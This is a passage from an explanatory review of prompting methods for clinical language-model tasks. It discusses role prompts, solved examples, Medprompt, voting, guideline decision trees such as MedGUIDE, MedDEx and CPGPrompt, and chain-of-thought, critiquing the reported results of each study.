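|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 beta | 74.3 | 90.0 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.3 | 79.3 | +10.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.0 | 88.6 | +8.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 70.0 | +7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6 | 75.7 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 62.1 | 67.9 | +5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 84.3 | +5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1 | 47.1 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 83.6 | 85.0 | +1.4 |
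| GPT-o3-mini | 81.4 | 79.3 | −2.1 |

The average gain is 6.4 points, which happens to match the review's figure, but results for individual models range from a loss to a gain of almost 16 points. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues write that the role improved every model, although their table shows GPT-o3-mini getting worse. The two models in the table that were built to reason before answering, DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-o3-mini, had a combined gain of almost zero.

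The gains in nine of the ten models are weaker evidence than they seem. On 28 questions, 6.4 points is fewer than two questions per model, and all ten models answered the same 28. If the dentist line changed how models handled two awkwardly worded statements, most of the scores would rise together. The researchers describe the improvement as not statistically significant.

The role may also have changed how the models answered, not what they knew. The marking rules counted any refusal or expression of uncertainty as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% on true/false questions, where random guessing would average 50%, so it may often have declined to commit to an answer. A model told that it is a dentist may hedge less. Reading the outputs would show whether this happened. In *Re*, a letter about the study, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out that the same role line had different effects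 on different models. They ask researchers to report the whole setup, including the retrieval settings, along with the prompt.

Larger tests outside medicine give little reason to expect a gain from assigning a role. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles on difficult academic questions and found no reliable improvement. Expert roles from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and roles such as a layperson or a young child often did. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected roles to help a lot when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today".

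In the published results, the physician role raised Llama 3.2's accuracy on PubMedQA from 59.5% with the original wording to 65.0%, its best score of the five wordings. This contradicts Hariprasad's broader conclusion that the role lowered accuracy for every model on every set of questions.

The largest loss in that study may be partly due to unreadable answers. Phi-3 Mini scored 26.5% on the licensing questions with the role and 48.0% with the bare wording. But Hariprasad limited each output to 10 tokens, and a model that begins by restating its role ("As a senior physician, I would...") can use up all 10 before giving an answer letter. Across the five wordings, 105 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 outputs on these questions contained no readable answer. If most of those came from the role prompt, they would explain much of the loss.

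### Roles that change which mistakes a model makes

Assigning a role can also change how readily a model recommends emergency care. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five medical models, four from the HuatuoGPT-o1 series plus MedGemma-27B. The models had to choose between staying home, routine care and emergency care for 1,466 patients who had come to an emergency department with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and for 201 routine cases. The prompts differed only in their opening line, which named an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a "helpful assistant", or was left out.

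The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on the emergency patients but often lowered it, by about 10 points, on the routine cases. The two effects largely canceled out when averaged over all patients.

This looks more like a lower threshold for choosing emergency care than a gain in expertise. Medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points in the smallest model. Most patients with a suspected stroke probably needed emergency care, so a model that sent everybody there would score very well on the first group and badly on the second. Abdullahi and colleagues didn't test a family doctor role, which might have had the opposite effect.

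Telling the model to act as a "cautious" or "bold" emergency physician did not control its threshold for choosing emergency care. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B chose emergency care for 72% of patients when told to be cautious and 69% when told to be bold. MedGemma-27B showed the reverse order, with 85% for cautious and 87% for bold. A hospital that wants more patients sent to emergency care would do better to write the criteria into the prompt and measure the result.

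More specific instructions about priorities have clearer effects. In *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning*, Harada (2026) gave GPT-5.2 Pro one of four clinician roles in January 2026. The clinician was either busy or had time, and either put safety first or was lean (efficient with tests and resources). The model assessed 28 invented emergency cases in Japanese twice in each role, for 224 runs in total.

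Four of the cases were traps, in which a quick, plausible action was dangerous unless another step came first. In the chest pain case, for example, the model had to rule out a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, before recommending anti-clotting drugs.

Harada measured how widely the model spread its suspicions by asking for five possible diagnoses with a probability p for each, then calculating their entropy:

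H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Five equally likely diagnoses give 2.32 bits, the maximum. The value falls toward zero as one diagnosis takes over.

| Role | Tests proposed (average) | Entropy (bits) | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Dangerous errors in trap cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, safety first | 3.38 | 2.00 | 56 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
| Busy, lean | 1.95 | 1.66 | 50 of 56 | 8 of 8 |
| Has time, safety first | 4.32 | 2.15 | 56 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
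| Has time, lean | 3.00 | 1.91 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 8 |

Time pressure cut about one test per patient, and the safety priority added about 1.3. The safety priority also improved the advice for patients going home from 2.6 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, mostly through clearer warning signs and time limits for coming back. The dangerous errors appeared every time the prompt combined time pressure with the lean priority, and never otherwise. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the danger, because the model in this role still ranked the right diagnosis first in 89% of runs.

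The eight errors come from only four cases, each run twice, and Harada alone scored the advice and the severity of errors. Harada also didn't test a prompt without a role, so we can't tell whether the safety-first roles improved on the model's normal behavior. The four roles may not have been perfectly matched, either. Harada's summary of the busy, safety-first role mentions doing things in the right order, which is what the traps tested, while the summary of the busy, lean role mentions being concise and considering discharge. Those details, rather than time pressure itself, could have caused the errors.

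Even so, the experiment suggests that telling a strong model what to prioritize affects its output, although telling it to be an expert has little effect. This matters for hospitals because people writing prompts for a busy department may naturally include "be efficient" or "keep it brief".

### Fixing the answer format

Requiring a format lets a program read the answers and can stop the model from leaving things out, but some models can't follow one. Meditron-7B had extra training on medical text but none in following instructions, and Hariprasad's program could find no "yes", "no" or "maybe" in 99% of the model's outputs on PubMedQA. The model's score of 2% is therefore a very poor measure of its medical knowledge.

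For longer answers, developers often ask for JSON, a format that labels each piece of information. Harada's prompts for all four roles required the same labeled fields, which covered tests, treatment, discharge advice, diagnoses that must not be missed, and a check of the model's own bias. Answers in the busy, lean role still failed every trap, so including a field for safety concerns doesn't guarantee that the treatment plan will reflect them.

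The order of the fields can matter because each token depends on the ones before it. The reasons can influence the answer only if "reasons" comes before "answer"; otherwise they can only justify what the model has already written.

Some evidence suggests that structure helps small models. Patel and colleagues describe a system for finding complications after surgery in which a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters more than doubled its F1 score with new prompts. These prompts added a field for reasoning, required JSON, and asked about one complication at a time. The three changes were made together, so the JSON may have contributed very little. Asking about one complication at a time seems at least as likely to explain the improvement.

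### Choosing solved examples

Solved examples show the model the format and level of detail of a good answer, and how to handle borderline cases. The prompt writer can pick examples at random, choose cases similar to the new one, balance them so that every possible answer appears equally often, or ask experts to choose and write them.

Bad examples can be worse than none. When Sadanandan and Behzadan put three solved questions before each test question, MedGemma-4B's accuracy dropped from 47.6% to 35.7%. The model answered A on 76% of questions, up from 46%, and scored just 3.5 points more than it would have by always answering A.

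The three examples seem to have biased the model toward one answer letter. If two of them had A as the answer, for instance, the model may have copied the pattern, but the paper doesn't give the examples' answers. It also describes the examples as curated in one place and randomly sampled in another. The researchers planned to compare random, balanced and subject-matched examples and to vary their order. Those tests could have identified the cause, but the paper reports no results for them. The obvious precaution is to vary the correct letter across the examples and check how often the model gives each letter.

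Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, compared ways of choosing examples. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the records of 200 fertility patients and the treatment plan doctors had chosen for each, then asked it to write out the reasoning that led from the records to the plan. The study therefore tested the model's ability to explain treatment decisions rather than make them.

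The first prompt had no examples. The second had five randomly chosen examples, all of standard or short-protocol in vitro fertilization (IVF), with brief reasoning. The third had six examples that physicians had picked to cover the main kinds of treatment, with carefully written, detailed reasoning. Two fertility specialists scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

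| Examples in the prompt | Logic and clarity | Use of key information | Clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
| Five random, brief | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 |
| Six chosen by physicians, detailed | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 |

The physicians' examples were significantly better than random examples or no examples on every measure. According to the abstract, random examples were no better than none, but the results section reports that they significantly improved clarity and use of information, though not clinical accuracy.

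In one case, a couple needed genetic testing of their embryos, which requires injecting a single sperm into each egg to keep stray DNA out of the sample. When given no examples or random ones, the model wrote that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's sperm was normal. The physicians' examples included a case with genetic testing, and the prompt containing them produced reasoning closer to the doctors' own.

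Liu and colleagues credit both the variety of the physicians' examples and the depth of their reasoning. Their results point more to depth. If variety were the main reason, the advantage over random examples should be largest for treatments that the random set left out. But clinical accuracy rose by 0.30 for IVF patients, whom the random set covered well, and for the two treatments it left out, accuracy rose by 0.32 (genetic testing) and 0.14 (sperm injection). The groups were small (22 patients had genetic testing), so this evidence is only suggestive. A cleaner experiment would compare brief and detailed reasoning on the same six cases.

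GPT-4o, used as a judge, detected none of this. Its average scores for the three prompts were between 3.96 and 4.00 on every measure, so a team relying on it would have concluded that the choice of examples made no difference.

### Medprompt: similar examples and voting

The best-known method for choosing examples by similarity is Medprompt, which Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2023 in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They wanted to know whether prompting alone could get GPT-4, a general model, past models with special medical training. It works like this:

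1. GPT-4 answers a large set of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The software keeps the questions it got right, along with that reasoning, and discards the rest.
2. For a new question, the software turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and finds the five stored questions with the closest embeddings.
3. The software places those five questions, with their reasoning and answers, before the new question.
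4. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time.
5. The software matches each letter to its original option and takes the most common answer.

Nori and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions from 81.7% to 90.2% by combining examples similar to the question, the model's own written reasoning, and voting across several answers. When they added the parts one at a time, random examples raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, the written reasoning by a little over 3, and voting by about 2. Replacing the random examples with similar ones added only about 1 point.

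A year later, the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *From Medprompt to o1*. With a simple prompt, it beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on most of the medical tests. o1-preview already did some of the reasoning that GPT-4 had needed Medprompt to do. Adding solved examples to the prompt made o1-preview perform worse. Voting could still help, but each extra vote requires generating another long answer.

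DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, but examples helped it in the fertility study. The difference may be due to the tasks. An exam question has one correct letter, and a strong model needs no help with the format. The fertility specialists wanted explanations that covered particular points in a particular way, and good examples efficiently show a model those points.

Voting also works without examples. Sivarajkumar and colleagues used it to combine five types of prompt. Hariprasad's results give a rough estimate of how much it helps, because the study's overall accuracy is the score of the majority answer across the five wordings. Excluding Meditron, the majority answer beat the average wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, with an average gain of about 3 points over all 12. It beat the best single wording in only four, but nobody knows in advance which wording will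 be best.

Voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer under all five wordings on 77 of 200 licensing questions. A clinician who rephrased one of those questions to check the answer would have been falsely reassured.

Disagreement between votes is more informative. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ran MedGemma-4B with the answer options in four different orders, agreement averaged 70%. They suggest that when agreement is low, software could withhold the answer and leave the question to a person. This would catch unstable answers, but not consistent ones like those Gemma 2 repeated five times.

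### Letting a model improve the prompt

Automatic prompt optimization uses software to rewrite prompts. A typical system runs a first prompt on cases with known answers, shows the mistakes to a language model, asks it for a better prompt, and repeats these steps, keeping whichever version scores highest. *AutoMedPrompt*, by Wu, Koo and colleagues (2025), applies this method to medical questions, using one model's written criticism of the answers to guide each revision of the instructions for Llama 3.

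Clinical evidence is still limited. Patel and colleagues cite a system for finding brain tumors on MRI scans in which refining the prompt raised sensitivity, the share of true cases found, from 0.84 to 0.98. Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of improvement, because a prompt that made the model report tumors more readily would also raise it while causing more false alarms.

Verhees and colleagues considered automatic optimization for their psychiatric notes but preferred prompts that clinicians write by hand, partly because a clinician can explain why each part is there. They also warn that an automatic system may fit its prompt too closely to the labeled cases. Luck plays a larger part when software picks the best of hundreds of prompts rather than the best of ten, and a set of 100 labeled notes would contain many chance patterns that a prompt could fit. An optimized prompt can also contain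 rules that work only because of quirks in one hospital's notes. Before using such a prompt, a hospital should compare it with the plain starting question on cases not used in the optimization, and have a clinician read the final text line by line.

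## Putting clinical guidelines into the prompt

Early chatbots often misjudged the strength of a guideline's evidence when the prompt didn't include the guideline's text. In *Prompt engineering in consistency and reliability with the evidence-based guideline for LLMs*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard to rate the evidence behind 34 recommendations from a US guideline on knee osteoarthritis, using a four-level scale. The web version of GPT-4 had the highest agreement with the guideline's own ratings, 62.9%, when given a prompt about three imaginary experts who reason separately, then discuss and revise their answers. For four of the five versions of GPT-3.5, a plain question worked best.

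Even 62.9% is only about 16 percentage points above the 47% that a model would score by always answering "limited", which is the guideline's evidence rating for 16 of the 34 recommendations. Only 6 of the 36 combinations of model and prompt scored above 47%. Rewording a question doesn't supply evidence ratings that the model lacks.

A model can recognize a guideline and still not follow it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) compared how often models recognized guideline content with how often they followed it in conversation. GPT-4o recognized the content 82.7% of the time but followed it only 41.8% of the time. With the guideline in the prompt, the model doesn't have to remember it, but still has to apply it to the patient.

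### Four forms of guideline prompt

| Form | What the prompt contains | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The whole guideline, which may cover dozens of kinds of patient | Find the part that applies, check the patient's facts against it, and write the recommendation |
| Retrieved passages | Pieces of the guideline that software selected for this case | The same, with the risk that a deciding sentence is missing |
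| Decision tree | Conditions and branches, often in JSON | Check each condition, follow the branches, and write the recommendation |
| Entry rules | A short list of conditions, each leading to a treatment scenario | Decide which rule fits, then write a plan from that scenario's text |

Decision trees and rules leave the model less to do, but someone has to prepare them, and any mistake they make in a branch of a tree affects every patient who reaches it.

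### One patient and nine rules

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduced US and Chinese lung cancer guidelines to nine scenarios. The rules below are a simplified version of theirs, and the first rule that fits decides the scenario. A "driver mutation" is a genetic change that promotes tumor growth and that a drug may be able to target.

| Order | Patient | Scenario |
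|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant spread, driver mutation, worse after earlier treatment | Later treatment, with driver mutation |
| 2 | Distant spread, driver mutation | First treatment, with driver mutation |
| 3 | Distant spread to five places or fewer, no earlier treatment | Limited spread |
| 4 | Distant spread, worse after earlier treatment | Later treatment, no driver mutation |
| 5 | Any other distant spread | First treatment, no driver mutation |
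| 6 | No distant spread, tumor already removed | Treatment after surgery |
| 7 | No distant spread, cancer in lymph nodes above the collarbone or across the chest | Not operable |
| 8 | No distant spread, cancer in the central chest nodes, or a large or invasive tumor | Possibly operable |
| 9 | Anyone else | Operable |

Surgeons had already removed a 1.8 cm lung tumor from one of the study's patients. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumor had a driver mutation in the EGFR gene. The cancer had not spread to distant parts of the body, so rule 6 is the first that applies. The patient's doctor prescribed osimertinib, a drug that targets EGFR mutations, for at least three years.

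A model can misread the facts of a case. LCAgent, an earlier system, overlooked the cancerous lymph node and assigned the wrong stage. Under these rules that mistake happens to be harmless, because rule 6 doesn't depend on lymph nodes, and LCAgent still recommended osimertinib. Overlooking the operation would be worse, because rule 9 would then apply and the model might recommend surgery for a tumor that had already been removed.

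The model can also read every fact correctly and still choose the wrong branch. It may apply rule 2 because of the EGFR mutation, although that rule is only for patients with distant spread. Overlapping rules make the choice harder. A patient with distant spread and a driver mutation who got worse after treatment fits rules 1, 2, 4 and 5, and rule 1 is the right choice only because the rules are applied in order.

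Finally, the written recommendation may be wrong or too vague. MedAgents, a system that simulates a discussion among specialists, never settled on a scenario for this patient and suggested chemotherapy or "any" EGFR-targeting drug. Scoring only the final plan can't separate these errors and can miss mistakes in earlier steps. LCAgent, for example, named the right drug after misreading the record.

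### MedGUIDE: adding the decision tree

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MedGUIDE*, tested the effect of including the relevant decision tree in the prompt. They used 55 trees for 17 cancers from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centers. GPT-4o listed every path through each tree, and 14 models wrote patient cases to match the paths. Each case became a multiple-choice question with every endpoint of its tree as an option. After filtering for quality, 7,747 of 16,000 questions remained.

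Because some questions had more options than others, Li and colleagues reported a weighted accuracy. A question with c options has a weight of 1 − 1/c, so one with two options counts 0.5 and one with five counts 0.8. The best of 25 models without the tree was GPT-4.1, at 0.63. The researchers then gave 17 of the models the relevant tree in JSON. Some of the results were:

| Model | Without the tree | With the tree |
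|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Meditron-70B | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Medalpaca-7B | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Medalpaca-13B | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Meditron-70B, a medical model, had the largest gain, from 0.230 to 0.462. Li and colleagues highlight this as a 102% improvement, but the percentage is large mainly because the starting score was low. Even with the tree, Meditron-70B did worse than Claude 3.5 Haiku did without it.

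The models that gained little were mostly small or old. The two Medalpaca models are early medical models, and Llama-3.2-1B has only about a billion parameters, so they may have been unable to follow a tree in JSON. DeepSeek-V3's result is harder to explain because the model started slightly ahead of Llama-3.1-70B, which gained 21 points. A fault in the run or the marking seems possible.

The gains would probably be smaller with a hospital's real notes, because the cases came from the trees and so each one includes the facts its tree requires. Some questions also give away the answer. One published case includes a plan to start arsenic trioxide consolidation, which is also the correct answer to its question about the next step in consolidation therapy. The six "medical experts" whose ratings guided the filtering were one third-year medical student and five people from fields such as stem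 cell biology and epidemiology, so it's not surprising that the filtering missed such questions.

Still, the models answered the same questions with and without the tree, and most of the capable ones gained 10 to 20 points with it. In another example, a boy had a bone cancer called Ewing sarcoma, and a scan showed that his lung tumors had disappeared. Without the tree, GPT-4.1 overlooked the importance of the scan and chose more chemotherapy with palliative surgery. With the tree, it matched the scan to the branch for a complete response in the lungs and chose correctly.

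### Choosing the branch by prompt or by code

If the rules are explicit, ordinary code can apply them. Lu and colleagues built a system called MedDEx that works this way:

1. A language model reads the record and fills in a fixed form, with fields for things like driver mutations, surgery and earlier treatment.
2. Code works out the cancer's stage from the extracted facts and applies the entry rules.
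3. The language model writes a plan using the guideline text for the chosen scenario.

They then tested whether better prompts could replace the code in choosing the scenario. The test used LungCURE, a set of 1,000 real lung cancer records that includes each doctor's treatment plan. Every method received the same completed form and the correct stage, so only the choice of scenario differed. "Exact" agreement means choosing the scenario that matched the doctor's plan, and "group" agreement means choosing one in the same broad group. Each prompt in the table keeps the additions from the rows above it.

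| How the scenario was chosen | Exact (%) | Exact, distant spread (%) | Exact, no distant spread (%) | Group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios | 38.3 | 4.9 | 69.4 | 54.4 |
| + entry rules | 59.5 | 49.1 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| + chain-of-thought | 58.3 | 52.1 | 64.2 | 94.2 |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4 | 11.0 | 58.2 | 93.3 |
| + majority vote of five answers | 36.1 | 12.5 | 58.2 | 93.3 |
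| Code | 79.9 | 86.8 | 73.5 | 94.2 |

The entry rules raised exact agreement by 21 points, and all of the gain came from patients with distant spread. This makes sense because names like "operable" are nearly clear without rules, while the scenarios for distant spread depend on combinations of mutation, earlier treatment and number of tumors.

Chain-of-thought prompting barely changed exact agreement, but it changed the kind of errors the model made. With the rules alone, the model chose the wrong group for 24.8% of patients, and the right group but wrong scenario for 15.7%. With chain-of-thought, these figures were 5.8% and 35.9%. The model became as good as the code at finding the group but much worse at choosing the scenario within it, a change that exact agreement alone would not show.

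The worked examples cut agreement for patients with distant spread from 52.1% to 11.0%. They may have led the model to favor a few scenarios, much as three solved questions seem to have led MedGemma-4B to favor the letter A. Counting how often the model chose each scenario would test this. Bad labels are an unlikely cause, because Lu and colleagues labeled the examples with the code's decisions, which matched the doctors' plans for 86.8% of these patients.

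The code applies its rules exactly, so its 20.1% disagreement with the doctors must have other causes. The model may have filled in the form incorrectly, the rules may oversimplify the guideline, or the doctor may have had a reason to depart from it. The reference could also be wrong, because a keyword program inferred each scenario from the doctor's plan, with no independent clinical review. A model that followed the rules perfectly would therefore have scored 79.9%. Even with the best prompt, the model scored about 20 points lower than that when it chose the branch itself.

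That result comes from a small model. The table of routing results omits its name, but the related analyses all used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the English records, and the study's other two models were about the same size. A leading model of late 2026 might have very little trouble with nine ordered rules, and Lu and colleagues used two such models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft the code. The experiment gives good reason not to assume that more elaborate prompts help, but it is weak evidence about how today's best models would perform.

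### What code can't fix

The code's reliability depends on the facts it receives. When the model filled in a form and the system had to work out the stage from the record, exact agreement was 67.0%. Agreement fell to 24.7% when the same code instead received a free-text description of the patient and the model's own guess at the stage. Most of that drop came from replacing the form with free text. A form requires the model to answer each question the rules depend on, and the code doesn't have to interpret prose.

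Even with the form, the model misread a lot. The stage the code calculated exactly matched the reference for only 26.9% of patients, compared with 8.1% when the model assigned the stage itself. The system still chose the right scenario for two thirds of patients because many of these errors don't affect that choice.

The advantage of code also varied by benchmark. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced MEGA-CDP, which scores both the final recommendation and the path to it. On this benchmark, MedDEx raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the correct conclusion from 83.2% to 96.3%. On MedGUIDE, it raised accuracy only from 68.8% to 69.7%, partly because the rules often left several options open and the model had to choose.

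### CPGPrompt: one question at a time

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also uses software to follow the tree, but a model answers a yes/no question at each step, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a sudden, extremely severe one). If a diagnosis requires two of three features, the model answers a separate question about each feature, and the software counts how many are present.

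The study tested GPT-4o on three guidelines, using invented cases that a language model had written from the guidelines' decision trees. The simpler task was to decide whether to refer the patient, and the harder one was to reach the exact action in the guideline. The last column shows what a system that refers every patient would score on the referral task, calculated from the published case counts.

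| Guideline | Cases | Possible actions | Exact action (F1) | Refer or not (F1) | Refer everybody (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 128 | 24 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Low back pain | 99 | 7 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prostate cancer | 96 | 11 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Deng and colleagues emphasize that the system never missed a patient who needed a referral. That is a strength, but the back pain and prostate cases could show little about whether it avoids unnecessary referrals, because all 99 back pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients needed a referral. Among the headache patients, 30 didn't, and the reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of them anyway. In a real clinic, where most headaches are harmless, that would lead to many unnecessary referrals.

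Since the software handled the branching, most of the wrong actions presumably came from wrong yes/no answers. With headaches, GPT-4o had trouble with negated phrases such as "denies neurological deficits". With back pain, it sometimes confused a first episode with pain that hadn't improved after several weeks. The prostate guideline relies more on numerical test results, which leave less room for interpretation. Some errors were made worse by the order of the questions, because the trees ask about emergencies first and one false "yes" near the top can end the process with an urgent referral.

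The trees needed checking because the model that built them from the guidelines sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis required. The researchers corrected the prompts or made small changes by hand. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried an adapted version without that human check. Qwen3.5-9B built a new tree for each question from three retrieved recommendations, and average accuracy on four sets of exam and diagnosis questions fell from 53.3% to 40.2%. This is a good reason not to have a small model build a new decision tree for each patient, though it isn't a fair test of the original method, and guidelines may have been of little use for many of the questions.

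### Selecting the right guideline first

Lu and colleagues found that a prompt with every relevant-looking guideline worked much worse than a prompt with only one. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B the guideline text for all nine lung cancer scenarios instead of just the selected one, its agreement with doctors' treatment plans fell from 65.5 to 49.8 on a 100-point scale. The extra text contained eight sets of plausible lung cancer recommendations meant for other kinds of patient.

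In another version of the system, the model chose one scenario from the list without seeing the entry rules. This selection method had an exact agreement of only 38.3%, but plan agreement dropped by just 4.7 points, to 60.8. So a single guideline section, often not the right one, worked better than all nine together. Neighboring scenarios probably share many of the same drugs, so using the section for a neighboring scenario would do less harm than mixing all nine.

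Retrieval is the usual way to narrow the text, but it can make results worse. On LungCURE, adding retrieved guideline passages lowered plan agreement in four of six combinations of model and language. For Qwen3-8B in English, agreement fell from 51.7 with a plain prompt to 44.0. The one large gain, from 2.8 to 38.4 for Llama-3.1-8B in English, is weak evidence that retrieval helps, because the 2.8 was probably some kind of failure. The same model scored 43.1 with a plain prompt on a harder version of the task.

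Retrieval also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedGUIDE, from 68.8% to 51.7%. The plain prompt probably included the whole tree, since Li and colleagues got 66.7% from the same model with the tree and 49.4% without it. If so, retrieval replaced the complete tree with fragments and lost most of its benefit.

The best evidence on recent models comes from a Google study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). It used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, to create 3,200 patient scenarios, and tested seven Gemini models on open-ended questions about diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the recommendations in 83.1% of scenarios with no guideline in the prompt and in 96.2% with the right excerpt. Every model did better with a condensed excerpt than with the full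 article.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the excerpts. The researchers wrote the scenarios and marking criteria from the same guideline sections they supplied as excerpts, so each excerpt was close to an answer key. A Gemini model graded the answers. Its grades matched physicians' ratings 89% of the time, but this was measured on the same 200 scenarios the team had used to adjust the grader's instructions. Even so, the result is consistent with the lung cancer experiments and suggests that irrelevant guideline text still worsens the answers of much stronger models.

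The models did worse when they had to find the right article themselves than when the researchers supplied it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which could choose up to five titles from a list of 354, included the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of diagnosis questions. This is a basic limit on guideline prompts, because most guidelines are organized by disease and it's hard to look up the right one before knowing what the patient has. Choosing more than about three articles didn't help much because the additional text offset most of the benefit.

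Including an outdated guideline in the prompt can make a model perform worse than including none. In 630 scenarios about recently changed recommendations, the models scored 70.9% on average without a guideline. Adding the updated guideline raised the average by 15 points, while adding the outdated one left every model scoring lower than it did without one. Guidelines from the wrong region had a similar effect. A hospital that puts a guideline in a prompt therefore needs someone to update it when the recommendations change.

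A more cautious design shows the doctor the guideline's own words. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Clean & Clear*, built such a system for a London hospital with Llama-3.1-8B. The model identifies the topic of a doctor's question, then picks the relevant lines from the matching guideline for the doctor to read. On a set of prepared questions about six guidelines, it found every relevant line, though only 43% of the lines it picked were relevant. An irrelevant line takes a doctor a few seconds to read, whereas in a prompt it might change the model's recommendation. The test was fairly easy, since the guidelines averaged only 950 words.

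### Is following the guideline the same as good care?

Most of the scores above count agreement with a guideline as success. A reasonable objection is that guidelines describe typical patients. Someone with kidney failure and heart disease may need a treatment that neither condition's guideline recommends on its own, and another patient may refuse the recommended drug or be unable to afford it. A doctor who departs from the guideline in these cases gives better care but would be marked wrong on most of these tests.

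Bergamaschi and colleagues' own data support the objection. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios. Only 50.5% of the plans counted as following the recommendations, but that doesn't mean half of the care was bad, since just 2.0% contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose. Most of the other plans that fell short left something out. Doctors tend to write short notes and spread tests over several visits, and more than half of these cases came from hospital or specialist medicine.

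Better agreement with guidelines may not lead to better health either. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomized trial in primary care in which an AI system improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, but it shows that better plans don't prove that outcomes will improve. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, a test based on a German hip replacement guideline, explicitly makes no claim about safety or effectiveness.

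These tests are still useful, though the objection limits what they can prove. If a model can't apply a rule stated in the prompt, there's little reason to trust its judgment about when to break that rule. For a patient who clearly fits the guideline, failing to follow it is usually a mistake. The tests are least informative about unusual patients, so a hospital should add some to its own test set: a patient who can't take the recommended drug, one with two conflicting conditions, and one whom the guideline doesn't cover.

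Grading errors by severity would also help. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a four-level scale that separates a missed routine check from a dangerous treatment and counts a clinically equivalent drug as correct. Fewer than 1% of the Gemini models' answers contained a major error, with or without a guideline, so most of the benefit of guideline prompts in that study came from fixing smaller errors and omissions.

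When a system departs from a guideline, a clinician needs to know why. MedDEx records the facts it extracted, the stage it calculated and the rule it applied, so a reviewer can see whether the model misread the chart or the rule doesn't suit the patient.

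## Asking for step-by-step reasoning on exam questions and diagnostic cases

A guideline prompt gives the model medical information. A request for step-by-step reasoning gives it none, and only changes what the model writes before its answer. That can still help, especially with calculations. Suppose a doctor asks how much antibiotic syrup an 18 kg child needs per dose. In this invented example, the daily amount is 40 mg per kg, split into three doses, and the syrup contains 50 mg per ml. A model that writes out its steps might produce:

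- 40 × 18 = 720 mg a day
- 720 / 3 = 240 mg a dose
- 240 / 50 = 4.8 ml a dose

When the model reasons step by step, it writes down each result and can use it in the next step, so no single step is hard. With a direct prompt, it has to produce "4.8" without having written down 720 or 240.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method by putting eight solved math problems, with the working written out, before each new one. On grade-school word problems, adding the working to these examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time. On problems that needed only one step, it barely improved accuracy or lowered it. It also failed to help models much smaller than 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

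Wei and colleagues then tested what caused the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it did about as well as when it answered directly, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either, so a prompt should ask for the reasons before the diagnosis.

### How written steps can lead to a wrong answer

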